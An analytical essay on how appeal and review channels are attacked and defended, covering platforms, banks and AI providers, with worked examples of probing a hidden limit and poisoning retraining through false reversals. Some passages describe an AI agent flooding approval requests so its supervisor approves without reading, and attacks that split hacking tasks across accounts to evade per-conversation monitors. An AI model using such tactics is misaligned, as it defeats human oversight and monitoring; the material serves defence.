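# Misuse of appeal and review channels, and how to defend them

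## What appeal channels do and how they are attacked

An appeal channel lets a person ask an organisation to reconsider a decision that went against them. Social networks run such channels for people whose posts or accounts they have removed. Banks and payment firms run them for customers whose transactions they have refused, credit bureaus for people who dispute an entry in their file, and online marketplaces for sellers they have suspended. Companies that operate AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, use a similar procedure called an approval request, in which the agent asks a human to allow an action before taking it.

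Anyone who fills in an appeal form can take up some of a reviewer's time and can sometimes get a decision changed. This is useful to people the operator has treated wrongly, but also to fraudsters, spammers and people with a grudge. Most ways of keeping out those who misuse the channel also keep out some of the people it is meant to help.

An appeal is a request for the operator to review a decision, made by the person affected by it. A complaint is a report made to get the operator to act against content, an account or a firm. EU legislators call an appeal a "complaint" and a report of illegal content a "notice".

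### From automated decision to outside review

Suppose a woman posts a photograph of her surgical scar on Instagram. A classifier, a model that sorts content into categories, estimates a 93% chance that the picture breaks the nudity policy, and the platform removes everything above 90%. The policy, the model and the threshold together form the decision rule, which separates what the platform allows from what it blocks. *User Appeals*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), lists a similar case, in which automation removed a post about breast cancer and the case later went to the Oversight Board. The Board makes precedent-setting decisions on moderation at Meta, which owns Instagram.

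Meta notifies the woman and lets her accept the decision or ask for another review. If she asks, she becomes an appellant, the person or program that files an appeal. Meta's *Appealed content* (2022) describes what happens next. The picture stays hidden while a reviewer looks at it. If that reviewer agrees with the removal, the picture stays down. Otherwise, another reviewer decides whether to restore it, and that decision is final within Meta. An appellant in the EU who still disagrees can go to an independent dispute body or to a court.

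A declined payment follows much the same path. A man tries to buy a laptop abroad, his bank's fraud model gives the purchase a high risk score, and the bank declines it within seconds. The only notice he gets may be the word "declined" on the shop's terminal and a text message asking whether the purchase was his. If his reply doesn't clear it, he appeals by phoning the bank. A member of staff then does the human review, checking who he is and deciding whether to release the payment. He can also go outside the bank, to a financial ombudsman if his country has one, or to a court.

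But the risks differ, because Instagram usually knows which account posted the picture, while the bank cannot be sure that the caller is its customer. Someone who stole the card has the same reason to phone and can tell the same story, and a clerk who believes it undoes the one control that worked.

### Why operators need appeals, and what a reversal rate measures

Automated decisions are sometimes wrong, and on a large platform even a small error rate means many people are treated unfairly. *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), which draws on interviews with practitioners, treats fully accurate moderation as impossible at scale. One interviewee concluded that a platform that will make errors has "to have a good appeals process".

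Operators also learn things from appeals that are hard to find out in other ways. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) describes platforms where software decides nearly every item and people's main job is to measure quality by sampling those decisions. Those people share a rulebook and training with the software. If the rulebook is wrong, the quality figure can be wrong too, and nobody inside the process will notice. Appeals can reveal such errors because people outside the process decide to file them.

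The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users in the EU appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal channels in about two years, and that platforms reversed almost 50 million of them (30%).

It is tempting to read that 30% as an error rate, but it isn't one. The reversal rate is the share of decided appeals in which the operator overturns its first decision, so it depends heavily on who appeals. Write *e* for the share of removals that are wrong, *w* for the share of wrongly treated users who appeal, and *r* for the share of rightly treated users who appeal anyway. If reviewers never err, then

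reversal rate = *e·w* / (*e·w* + (1 − *e*)·*r*)

Suppose a hypothetical platform removes a million posts, 2% of them wrongly, and can offer either a longer appeal form or a one-click button. It would probably receive more appeals with the button, since TSPA notes that many more users appeal when a single click is enough, even if they have little chance of winning.

| | Longer form | One click |
|---|---|---|
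| Appeals from the 20,000 wrong removals | 6,000 (30%) | 8,000 (40%) |
| Appeals from the 980,000 right removals | 9,800 (1%) | 29,400 (3%) |
| Appeals to review | 15,800 | 37,400 |
| Reversal rate | 38% | 21% |
| Error rate | 2% | 2% |

The reversal rate nearly halves even though the classifier is unchanged and the platform corrects more of its mistakes. Operators who treat a falling reversal rate as progress could therefore be mistaken, as could regulators who treat a high one as a scandal.

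*Accounting for Trust and Safety* recommends a weaker inference, which is to treat reversals as a minimum count of wrongful removals. With the longer form, the platform reversed 6,000 of a million removals, so by its own standards at least 0.6% were wrong. The true share may be higher, because some wronged users don't appeal. But if adversaries win appeals with false evidence, reversals no longer give a reliable minimum, so an attack on the channel also damages the operator's best outside check on its own accuracy.

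TikTok's figures for the second half of 2025 show how hard it is to compare accuracy rates with appeal reversal rates. TikTok said that 97.6% of its automated removals in the EU later proved accurate, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. Yet Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, calculates from the platforms' own reports that TikTok reversed 46.2% of the 15.4 million appeals it decided. Both percentages could be correct if users mostly appeal the decisions that were wrong, but the absolute numbers are harder to reconcile. TikTok removed about 112 million items, 93.8% of them automatically, so an error rate of 2.4% implies about 2.5 million automated mistakes, compared with about 7.1 million reversals. Part of the gap may come from appeals about other things, such as suspended accounts or reduced visibility, and Maynard's count includes partial reversals.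 Explaining the gap would require both rates for the same set of decisions.

Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing to a self-graded error rate that EU law provides. That seems wrong, since Article 15 of the same law requires platforms to report reversals and, separately, indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. Another reason for caution is that the rate varies widely between services, from 9.6% of appeals at YouTube to 93.5% at the clothing marketplace SHEIN. A seller who corrects a faulty listing and then appeals can win even though the first decision was right, which may explain some of the high rates at marketplaces.

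### What the Digital Services Act requires

That law is the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, which governs online platforms. Its appeal rules cover decisions a platform makes because it considers content illegal or against its terms, so they apply to the photograph but not to the bank's refusal of the laptop payment. Small firms are mostly exempt.

Article 20 requires platforms to have an internal appeal channel where users can contest a decision electronically and free of charge for at least six months after it is made. The right covers removals, reduced visibility, suspensions of service or of an account, and limits on earning money from content. People who reported something may also contest the platform's decision on their report. The channel must be easy to use, and the Act's preamble rules out formal hurdles such as making users cite legal provisions.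 Platforms must give a reasoned answer, and must reverse the decision without undue delay when the appeal contains sufficient grounds. They must decide appeals "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely" by automated means, which forbids fully automated appeals but doesn't specify how much attention a person must give each one.

Article 21 adds outside review by independent dispute bodies that national regulators certify. A user may choose any certified body without first using the internal appeal. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in highly complex disputes, and charges the user nothing or a nominal fee. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and refunds the user's reasonable expenses. If the user loses, they owe the platform nothing unless the body finds manifest bad faith. The decision does not bind either side, but both must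 engage in good faith. A platform may refuse to take part if a dispute over the same content and grounds has already been resolved.

The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, an external study published in November 2026, found the system operational but still developing. It identified problems with which decisions are eligible, how platforms share case information and tell users about the option, who pays what, and whether platforms carry out the results. Dispute settlement bodies overturned platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. This is not the platforms' error rate either, because the disputed cases are not a random sample and the bodies sometimes lack evidence. According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), platforms were unable or unwilling to hand over the content it needed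 for an independent review in the vast majority of its account-suspension cases.

Article 23 of the Act requires platforms to warn people who frequently submit "manifestly unfounded" appeals or reports, and then to stop processing their appeals and reports for a reasonable period. Maynard counts about 1.65 million such suspensions over appeals in half a year, nearly all at YouTube. Platforms must judge each case individually, weighing at least the number of unfounded submissions, their share of everything the person submitted, the gravity of the misuse and, where they can tell, the person's intention. They must also publish their policy on misuse, with examples.

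According to the preamble, an appeal is manifestly unfounded when a layperson can see that it is "without any substantive analysis". Sending the same empty appeal two hundred times meets this narrow test, but attaching a competent forgery does not, because a reviewer has to analyse the document to discover the fraud. Article 23 therefore covers crude misuse but not most skilled misuse, though the Act allows platforms to take other lawful measures against the latter.

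### Four attacks

Adversaries want different things from a channel, and a defence that stops one of them may do nothing about another.

| What the adversary wants | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the decision rule | Probing: submitting cases or appeals in order to learn the rule from the answers | A seller of fake pills posts twenty wordings of one advert and appeals each removal to find the phrase that triggers it |
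| Exhausted reviewers | Deliberate flooding: sending more, or longer, submissions than reviewers can handle | A spam ring appeals 50,000 account bans in a weekend, hoping that hurried staff will restore some |
| A wrongful reversal | False evidence | A suspended marketplace seller uploads a forged supplier invoice |
| Harm to a third party | False complaints | A shop reports a rival's best-selling product as counterfeit in the week before Christmas |

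Attackers can combine these methods. The spam ring may flood the queue so that nobody looks closely at its forgeries. It may also spread its appeals over linked accounts (accounts controlled by the same person or group) to get around per-account limits. Approval requests are also vulnerable to flooding. An agent that has picked up malicious instructions can ask for approval so often that its supervisor starts clicking "allow" without reading the requests.

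False complaints differ somewhat from other attacks because the adversary uses the reporting tool and the victim needs to appeal. An operator that makes appeals slow or expensive to stop forgers and spammers also makes false complaints more damaging.

TSPA's guide plays down the problem by arguing that blatant bad actors are unlikely to waste time on appeals, except perhaps in protest. That is plausible for a vandal with a throwaway account and a form that takes ten minutes, but much less so when the account earns money or software writes the appeals. The guide itself notes that owners of spam websites can remove banned material, win an appeal and then put it back. There is also evidence that volume alone can do damage. Meta wrote in 2022 that it might not be able to review every appeal during busy periods.

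### Honest people who file in large numbers

Flooding describes the load on an appeal channel, and it can happen without an adversary. A faulty classifier update can wrongly remove 100,000 posts overnight and bring in tens of thousands of good appeals, meaning appeals that a careful reviewer with all the facts would grant. TSPA warns that policy changes cause large spikes in appeals. Meta gives the example of a spam attack, which leads to more removals and so more appeals, without any rise in mistaken decisions. An operator that responds to a surge by tightening limits on appeals may shut people out in the week when it has wronged the most users.

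A single user can also file many appeals for ordinary reasons. A news publisher that posts thousands of videos will have more removals to contest than a private user, so the share of unfounded appeals matters as well as the number. Forty hopeless appeals out of a thousand suggest a busy publisher. If all forty of a user's appeals are hopeless, that may point to misuse, though the user may only have misunderstood the rules.

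According to a summary on Lexis+, Austria's data protection authority declined in April 2020 to pursue a complaint it considered excessive because the same person had filed 77 similar complaints against different organisations in 20 months. The EU's Court of Justice later ruled that a high number of complaints is not enough by itself, and that the authority has to show an abusive intention.

### Why easy channels are also cheap to attack

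Most features that help a wronged user also help an adversary. A specific reason for a removal lets the user contest it and lets a prober adjust the next attempt. A short form saves both of them effort. In the invented example above, the one-click button corrected 2,000 more mistakes but required 21,600 more reviews, even with no one attacking it. Friction, meaning any money, time or effort a person must spend to get a review, has the opposite effect: it reduces the number of reviews, but fewer mistakes are corrected.

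Allowing repeated appeals helps both good and bad appellants. Suppose reviewers wrongly refuse 20% of good appeals and wrongly grant 5% of bad ones, and that their mistakes are independent. A second attempt raises a good appellant's chance of success from 80% to 96%, while ten attempts give a bad appellant a 40% chance. Meta's rule that two reviewers must favour a post before it returns lowers both chances for a single appeal, to 1 in 400 for a bad one and 64% for a good one. In reality, reviewers share training and guidelines, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and extra attempts and extra reviewers both change less than these figures suggest.

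EU regulators have recently pushed to make reporting and appeals easier. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the Commission made commitments by Meta legally binding. Users will be able to reach the tool for reporting illegal content within two clicks, instead of the previous 11 to 20. The Commission had preliminarily found that appellants could not explain themselves or supply evidence, so they will get a text box and room for up to three files. Meta has four months to make the changes. A woman with a surgical scar will be able to use the text box to give context that the classifier missed. The changes also help attackers, because a forger can attach fake evidence and a malicious competitor can reach the reporting tool as quickly as a fraud victim.

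## Limiting what an appeal reveals about the decision rule

Every decision reveals something about the rule behind it. If a seller of fake pills posts two versions of an advert and the operator removes only one, the seller learns that the difference between them matters. In machine-learning terms, the seller now has two labelled examples, each pairing an input with the operator's decision. Someone probing the rule can often collect such examples without filing an appeal.

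Someone probing the decision rule can learn more from an appeal than from the original decision. A person has reviewed the case, so the outcome is a better guide to what the operator will finally allow. The reply may also give reasons, which narrow down what caused the block. Some operators also use appeals to improve their models, which gives appellants a small influence over the rule itself. Embark Studios, which makes the online shooter *ARC Raiders*, writes in *Ensuring Fair Play* (2026) that a person reviews every ban appeal and that this work helps "to test and refine" its anti-cheat systems.

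Appeals are slow and leave a record, so a prober who can learn the same thing by posting another advert has little reason to appeal. Appealing becomes attractive when the first decision reveals little about the rule, for example when software blocks almost everything in some category and reviewers then release part of it.

### Finding a hidden limit in ten answers

Suppose a payment firm blocks every transfer that new customers send to a certain country. On appeal, a reviewer releases the transfer if it is no larger than a secret limit between €0 and €1,000. The limit is €637, and a fraudster wants to find it.

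Someone wants to find the largest transfer a reviewer will release on appeal, and he knows the limit is between €0 and €1,000. He sends €500, appeals, and gets the transfer released. He then tries €750, which the reviewer refuses, and €625, which the reviewer releases. Each answer halves the remaining range, so after ten appeals he knows the limit to within €1,000 / 2¹⁰, or about €0.98.

If the firm takes three days to answer and allows each account three appeals in total, the fraudster can save time by opening more accounts and testing several amounts at once. Testing 31 evenly spaced amounts divides the range into 32 equal parts, and the answers show which part contains the limit. A second round of 31 does the same within that part.

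| Strategy | Appeals | Accounts | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One amount at a time | 10 | 4 | 30 |
| 3 amounts at a time, five rounds | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| 31 amounts at a time, two rounds | 62 | 21 | 6 |
| 1,023 amounts at once | 1,023 | 341 | 3 |

A fraudster can defeat the cap alone with four accounts, which are easy to get, and the delay alone by sending all 1,023 appeals from one account on the same day. With both in place, the fraudster must either wait a month or find hundreds of accounts.

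Wrong answers also slow him down. If reviewers err at random in 10% of appeals, all ten answers are right only 35% of the time, and an early error can leave him hundreds of euros off. He can instead appeal five times at each amount and go with the majority, which succeeds about 92% of the time. This takes 50 appeals and 17 accounts, but still fits into 30 days because the five appeals run at the same time. A more efficient search would need fewer appeals, though the information-theoretic minimum is about 19 on average if he wants to be nearly certain.

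Adding such errors deliberately would be a bad idea. An operator with 6,000 good appeals would refuse 600 of them to make one fraudster use 13 more accounts. Errors that reviewers make consistently don't slow him at all. If they always release €700 by mistake, he still learns that €700 will be released.

### Rules with thousands of features

Real decision rules rarely depend on one number. In *Adversarial Learning*, the classic treatment of this harder case, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how many yes-or-no answers a spammer needs to get a message past a spam filter while changing it as little as possible from the one they would like to send.

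Their adversary starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it allows. He changes the blocked message one feature at a time until it matches the other. The feature whose change flips the filter's decision must carry weight. If the features are continuous and the filter adds them up with fixed weights, he can then measure every other weight with the halving search from the transfer example. The number of queries grows only moderately with the number of features.

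Filters that look at whether words are present or absent are harder to work out. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the outcome is NP-complete, meaning that no efficient general method is known or expected. But a spammer can get past the filter without knowing its full rule. He can start from a message that passes and undo his changes one by one, or replace two changes with a single different one, keeping each step that still passes. When no further step works, the message has at most twice the smallest number of changes needed to pass.

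They tested this on filters trained with 500,000 Hotmail messages. Among the runs that found a starting point, the median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the word list. Over half of the disguised messages were within 17% of the lowest possible cost. At three appeals per account, that many queries would take between 3,000 and 87,000 accounts. An attacker is unlikely to run this attack through an appeal form when sending test emails is free.

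That comparison slightly understates the risk. Lowd and Meek designed their algorithm to be easy to analyse and noted that someone who knows the domain can use far fewer queries. A notice that names the offending phrase also lets an attacker skip the first stage of the search. Lowd and Meek left open how well the attack works against noisy filters and filters that change often, and both conditions are normal where people review appeals.

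*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) examines what people do once they know the rule. It models a game between a Jury, which publishes a classifier, and a Contestant, who may change his input before the Jury classifies it. Rejection is worth −1 to him and acceptance +1, so he will change his input whenever that gets him accepted at a cost below 2. The Jury wants to classify people by what they were like before they changed anything.

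"Strategic Classification" opens with the example of a school that admits pupils by the number of books at home, since that number correlates with success. Suppose the school wants households with at least 50 books, admission is worth 2 to a family, and each extra book costs 0.1. A family will then buy up to 19 books to get in, because a twentieth would bring the cost to 2. The school can respond by publishing a threshold of 69. Families with 50 books will buy 19 more, families with 49 will give up, and the school will admit exactly the households it wanted without keeping anything secret. But every family with between 50 and 68 books now has to buy some to get what it was already entitled to. Similarly, when an operator raises its standard of proof because forgers have learned the old one, honest appellants who met the old standard may have to supply more evidence.

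Hardt and colleagues found efficient, nearly optimal rules for a class of cost functions that includes the books example, and proved that the problem is NP-hard in general. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that no efficient algorithm can find even a rule that beats its close neighbours, unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false. Operators therefore can't expect to compute a rule that is safe to publish. The original game also leaves out the chance that someone checks the Contestant's claims afterwards, and *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) proposes adding this audit risk. This seems the more promising direction for appeals, because checking a sample of supplier invoices by phone burdens forgers but mostly spares honest sellers.

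### Evidence that people probe through appeals

Documented cases of people using appeals to probe a decision rule are scarce. Operators who catch a prober have little reason to publicise it, and a prober who succeeds looks like an ordinary appellant, so the scarcity is weak evidence about how common probing is. The available evidence is mostly operators' statements about what they fear, plus evidence from attacks that use ordinary submissions rather than appeals.

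The most direct statement of this risk comes from a Google (2011) post about requests to reconsider a website's spam penalty. Google wrote that it could not give specific feedback on individual requests and wanted to inform site owners "without letting spammers probe how to do more harm to users". It did not describe any actual attempt at such probing.

According to Riot Games' *Vanguard x VALORANT*, the studio often detects a cheater immediately but bans the account later, because instant bans would let cheat developers test its detection. A developer would only have to alter the cheat, open a new account and see whether that account was banned. This kind of testing doesn't involve appeals, but giving a precise reason in response to a ban appeal would speed it up.

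There is better evidence that guilty users appeal at all, which TSPA's guide described as unlikely. PUBG's *Dev Letter* (2025) reports that about 70% of the ban appeals it analysed came from confirmed users of cheat programs, some of whom appealed repeatedly. The studio confirmed the cheating itself and doesn't say how many of the remaining 30% were false bans. The figure makes probing through appeals more plausible but doesn't show that it happens, since cheaters may appeal just because they have nothing to lose and might succeed.

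AI providers publish totals that reveal even less about motives. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals for the first half of 2026. For the second half of 2025, Anthropic reported 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. The share of bans that led to an appeal stayed around 3.5%, while the reversal rate rose from 3.3% to 10.6%. That rise could reflect more mistaken bans, more careful reviewers or more persuasive false appeals.

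Ordinary query attacks give a better idea of how many accounts a determined adversary can get. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to train their own. One proxy service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. These laboratories wanted the model's abilities, not to learn where it blocks requests. But with three appeals each, 24,000 accounts could file 72,000 appeals, enough for the one of Lowd and Meek's attacks that needs fewer queries. A per-account cap therefore stops amateurs but does little against anyone who buys accounts in bulk.

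According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, users must log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form. This makes probing through ban appeals harder, because anyone who wants to do it must first get an account banned.

### Delay, batching and changes of reviewer

Riot Games concedes that some players suffer while a detected cheater stays in the game. When an operator delays its answers to appeals, it harms the people it has already wronged. If a platform holds back its answers for three days and 6,000 of the appeals are valid, the posts in those appeals stay hidden for another 18,000 days in total. If a bank has refused a customer's payment for a laptop, an answer three days late may be worthless to him.

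To hide the outcome of an appeal from a prober, the operator has to delay both grants and refusals. If it delayed only refusals, the prober would soon learn to read silence as a refusal. The method therefore unavoidably makes good-faith appellants wait as well.

Batching delays decisions by releasing them on a fixed schedule. If the payment firm sends all its answers on Mondays, the ten-step search takes ten weeks, and an appellant whose case was ready on a random day waits three and a half days longer on average. Unlike an ordinary delay, batching also lets reviewers compare a week's decisions before sending them. They may catch inconsistent answers, or notice that someone has asked about 31 evenly spaced amounts.

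Delay makes the most sense where the decision rule is hard to replace and waiting does little harm, as with a cheat detector that took a year to build. It makes less sense for a frozen bank account or a news report removed on election day, because waiting can do more harm in those cases.

Operators can also blur the rule by sending appeals to reviewers who apply it differently, but this hinders probers too little to justify the harm it does. Suppose one reviewer at the payment firm approves transfers up to €600 and another up to €680. The fraudster can no longer find a single limit, but he can find the lower one and stay below it, or keep sending €680 until he draws the lenient reviewer. Two honest customers with identical €650 transfers, however, can get opposite answers. TSPA warns that a mismatch between moderators and appeal reviewers can lead to penalties that the two groups repeatedly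 lift and reimpose, which undermines trust in both.

Riot Games' anti-cheat team accepts some arbitrariness. Its *Vanguard x LoL* describes hiding signals behind "seemingly arbitrary bans". A player who cheated loses nothing he was entitled to when the timing of his ban looks random, but a player banned by mistake has a much harder time contesting the ban.

### Linking appeals across accounts

A reviewer has no reason to suspect a single €531.25 transfer, but will recognise a ladder when all 31 amounts appear side by side. Linking related appeals is therefore the obvious defence against probers with many accounts, and it delays nobody unless the operator chooses to add a delay.

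The older technique looked for runs of similar queries within one account. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that an attacker can evade it by using several accounts, and that innocent series of similar inputs, such as stills from a security camera, can trigger it. Recent work therefore pools evidence across accounts.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack and a defence. The attack splits a hacking task into harmless-looking pieces and gives each to an AI agent on a different account. A standard monitor that read one conversation at a time caught only about 20% of these attacks. At the same false-alarm rate, it caught nearly all attacks that kept the pieces in one conversation. The defence gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar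 requests from other accounts. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads them together. The defence caught attacks about 30% earlier than standard monitors and added almost no delay for around 99% of traffic, but its advantage shrank as innocent traffic grew.

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) shows how much that volume matters. It tested whether a provider could spot coordinated accounts from their queries alone. On 17 weeks of real chat traffic, the monitor caught simple campaigns in 86–100% of weeks with about 2% false alarms, while monitors that judged each account separately had caught essentially none in earlier tests. But the planted accounts made up 14–50% of the accounts it observed. When they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable.

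That is a problem for a large appeal channel, where the fraudster's 21 accounts would be 0.13% of 15,800 appellants. The operator would have to narrow the search first, for instance to appeals about one policy. If only 100 other people had appealed about it that week, the 21 accounts would be 17% of the total. Even then, the monitor would have less data on each account, since Khilar observed only accounts with at least ten queries a week and a capped appellant files three.

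Finding a campaign's accounts is easier when some are already known to be bad. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar could recover 96–100% of them, although the test assumed that the campaign's size was known. Timing also helps. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) used only the start and end times of requests. Starting from 20% of a campaign's accounts, its method ranked the rest near the top of all accounts within 20 minutes, for several common ways of sharing work between accounts. An attacker can evade the method by tying each worker to one account, but this slows the attack somewhat when quotas are tight. Appeals arrive far more slowly than automated queries, so their timing would probably be less informative.

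Both papers found that honest groups can look like a campaign because they coordinate too, and this weakness matters more for appeals than for chat traffic. When innocent users ran a standard set of test questions from three or ten accounts, the query monitor raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks. Khilar writes that timing shows "that accounts share machinery, not why", since a company that spread its work over several accounts produced the same timing pattern as a campaign.

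Many appeals match for honest reasons. Victims of the same faulty update may describe the same problem, union members may use a template letter, and an agency may appeal for forty shops from one office. The operator should therefore send matching appeals to one reviewer together, and should not refuse them because they match. If the appellants turn out to be victims of a bug, the operator can correct all the cases at once.

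### How much to explain

Vague replies are the easiest defence for the operator. Akros, which makes anti-cheat software, tells banned players in *I want more information about my account ban* that it keeps detailed records of each detection but does not disclose the violation, because disclosing it would only help cheat developers. Players may still appeal, but they must do so without knowing what violation they are accused of.

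The reason for a decision can reveal far more than the decision itself. A yes or no carries at most one bit of information, while a choice among eight stock reasons carries up to three. A fraudster told that a transfer was €85 over the limit could work out the exact limit immediately and stop searching for it.

Cory Doctorow argues against this kind of secrecy in an essay on his site Pluralistic. He treats moderation as a security problem, and in security a system is considered fragile if it is safe only while outsiders don't understand it. He grants that secrecy stops weak attackers, but says committed trolls have time to create throwaway accounts and learn by trial and error what is allowed. They can then stop just short of what moderators count as harassment. Worse, they can goad a victim into breaking a rule the victim has never seen, then report the breach in precise detail. Hardt and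 colleagues also call secrecy "not a robust solution", since outsiders can often learn a rule from its outcomes, though they accept that some tasks may need it.

The transfer example supports Doctorow's point about capable attackers, who need only four accounts and a month. It also supports the operators, because the same attacker would need only minutes if there were no delays and the reasons given were helpful. Riot Games claims only that waiting keeps its detection methods valid for longer, which is a modest and believable claim.

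Doctorow's comparison with encryption is less convincing. Cryptographers publish their algorithms but keep the key secret, and a wrong guess at a key gives no hint about where the right one lies, whereas someone probing a threshold can learn from a wrong guess which way to move. A threshold is therefore hard to keep secret, as Doctorow would expect, but publishing it may still do harm.

Operators should explain what they forbid, but can reasonably keep quiet about the clues they use to find it. If a rule bans adverts for prescription drugs and a seller responds by no longer advertising them, the operator has got what it wanted and loses nothing by explaining the rule in full. But if the seller learns that the filter looks for a certain phrase, they can change the phrase and carry on advertising. For the woman with the surgical scar, "we removed this photograph under our nudity policy" is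 enough to write a good appeal, and the classifier's score of 93% would help her very little.

Two years after declining to give specific feedback, Google (2013) let site owners look up what kind of spam penalty applied and which part of the site it affected. Its example was user-generated spam in a site's forum. This tells the owner where to clean up, but not which signals Google used to detect the spam.

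Partial disclosure can also work for numeric limits. If the payment firm announced that its limit lies between €500 and €750, the fraudster would need eight appeals instead of ten, and every honest customer would know that a €300 transfer is safe. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) studies a formal version in which the operator reveals a set of possible rules that includes the true one. Choosing the best set is NP-hard in general, but an operator can find a decent range by considering which customers each range would help.

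Saying too little can do harm that operators rarely see, because people who don't understand a decision may never appeal. In a post on OpenAI's user forum, *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter of cybersecurity staff says that OpenAI closed their account for "cyber abuse" and rejected their appeal with a form reply that ruled out any more. The recruiter guesses that pasting in the CVs of security testers triggered a classifier. The story is one-sided and unverified, and the guess may be wrong, but if it is right, one sentence about the type of content involved would have let the user explain it in the first appeal. The Digital Services Act also limits how vague online platforms can be, because it requires them to give reasoned answers.

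### Keeping false reversals out of the training data

If the operator retrains its model on reversed decisions, an adversary who wins appeals can change the decision rule as well as learn it.

Suppose the training data contain 200 adverts with the phrase "herbal support", and careful reviewers have labelled 190 of them as fake medicines. The model estimates that an advert with this phrase has a 95% chance of being bad, and the platform removes any advert above 90%. A ring of sellers then wins appeals with forged licences, and the platform adds each reversal to the data as an acceptable advert. Twelve reversals are enough to lower the share of bad adverts to 190 out of 212, or 89.6%. After retraining, the platform lets through all adverts with the phrase, including those of sellers who never appealed.

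If reviewers wrongly grant 5% of bad appeals, the ring needs about 240 appeals to win twelve, or 80 accounts with three appeals each. That is enough only because the platform learns from reversals and ignores refusals. If it had also added the 228 refused appeals as bad adverts, the share would have stayed at 95%. Recording both outcomes is therefore an easy first defence, but it fails against better forgers, because a ring that wins half its appeals can push the share below 90% with 26 appeals.

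Even honest reversals are awkward to use as training data. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* describes a reversal as the platform's own concession, not as independent truth, and reversals cover only decisions that someone chose to appeal. If reviewers use AI, fabricated feedback could also lead the model to abandon a correct verdict. *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (2026) tests this attack on hate-speech moderation.

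Some reversals are not evidence about the individual case. In Shen's *Urgent*, a thread on Google's AI developer forum about a disabled account, someone replied that everyone affected by recent bans over third-party tools would be unbanned automatically. That may well have been the right remedy, but a model trained on the restored accounts as examples of good behaviour would also learn from any abusive ones among them.

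The remedy is to separate what happens to the appellant from what happens to the model. No operator appears to have published a tested procedure, but the following steps follow from the attack:

1. Restore the post or account as soon as the appeal succeeds, and put the label in quarantine, together with the reviewer's reason and any known links to other accounts.
2. Count a group of linked accounts once, so that eighty accounts under one owner cannot supply eighty lessons.
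3. Have a second team check a random sample of the quarantined labels against the original evidence, without seeing the first reviewer's verdict. It should check forged documents with whoever supposedly issued them.
4. Train one version of the model with the new labels and one without, and compare them on a fixed set of cases that contains no appeal outcomes. If adverts with one phrase suddenly pass, find out which appeals caused it.
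5. Keep a record of which labels went into each version, so that engineers can take out a bad batch and retrain.

The same caution applies to software that looks for people probing the rule. Khilar's detectors learned what normal traffic looks like from previous weeks, so a campaign that grew slowly during those weeks came to look normal. Detection fell sharply for every detector tested, and almost to zero for two of them. An operator can keep an older reference period for comparison, but this causes more false alarms when honest behaviour changes.

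Quarantine also burdens people with good appeals. The woman gets her photograph back immediately, but the classifier keeps removing similar pictures until her label leaves quarantine, so other people have to appeal as she did. A month-long quarantine might suit fake medicines, where adversaries have money at stake. Few people have any reason to lie about surgical scars, so checking a small sample within a day or two should be enough.

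## Working out when a flood of appeals will overwhelm reviewers

Linking appeals across accounts and checking quarantined labels both take reviewers' time, and a flood of appeals can use up that time. Whether it does depends mainly on the arrival rate, which is how many appeals come in each day, and capacity, which is how many the reviewers can decide each day. Undecided appeals form the backlog.

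### Queues below and above full capacity

When arrivals exceed capacity, the backlog grows by the difference. A team that can decide 1,000 appeals a day and receives 1,100 falls behind by another 100 every day. Queues also form when capacity is sufficient, because appeals arrive unevenly and reviewers can't use a quiet morning to read what will come in that afternoon. The simplest queue formula gives the average time from filing to decision:

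mean time in the system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

With capacity for 1,000 appeals a day, it gives these results:

| Arrivals per day | Mean time from filing to decision | Average number of undecided appeals |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3 minutes | 1 |
| 900 | 14 minutes | 9 |
| 990 | 2.4 hours | 99 |
| 1,100 | No stable average | Grows by 100 a day |

A 10% rise in arrivals, from 900 to 990, makes the average time an appeal takes ten times as long. A team that runs at 90% of capacity therefore has much less room for more appeals than its short waits suggest.

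The formula assumes that appeals arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that most reviews are short while a few are very long (an exponential distribution). It also assumes that no appellant gives up and that a single reviewer works day and night, taking one appeal at a time. The result is a long-run average, and at 990 arrivals the queue takes weeks to get close to it.

The model's least realistic assumption is the single reviewer, who would have to decide an appeal every 86 seconds. Suppose instead that the operator staffs 50 desks around the clock and each review takes 72 minutes on average. Capacity is still 1,000 appeals a day, but the mean time to a decision becomes about 77 minutes with 900 arrivals a day and 3.4 hours with 990. Waits still grow steeply near full capacity, and they grow faster if review times vary more, because one very long case holds up others behind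 it. In the single-reviewer model with 990 arrivals a day, doubling the standard deviation of review times raises the mean time to a decision from 2.4 hours to about 6.

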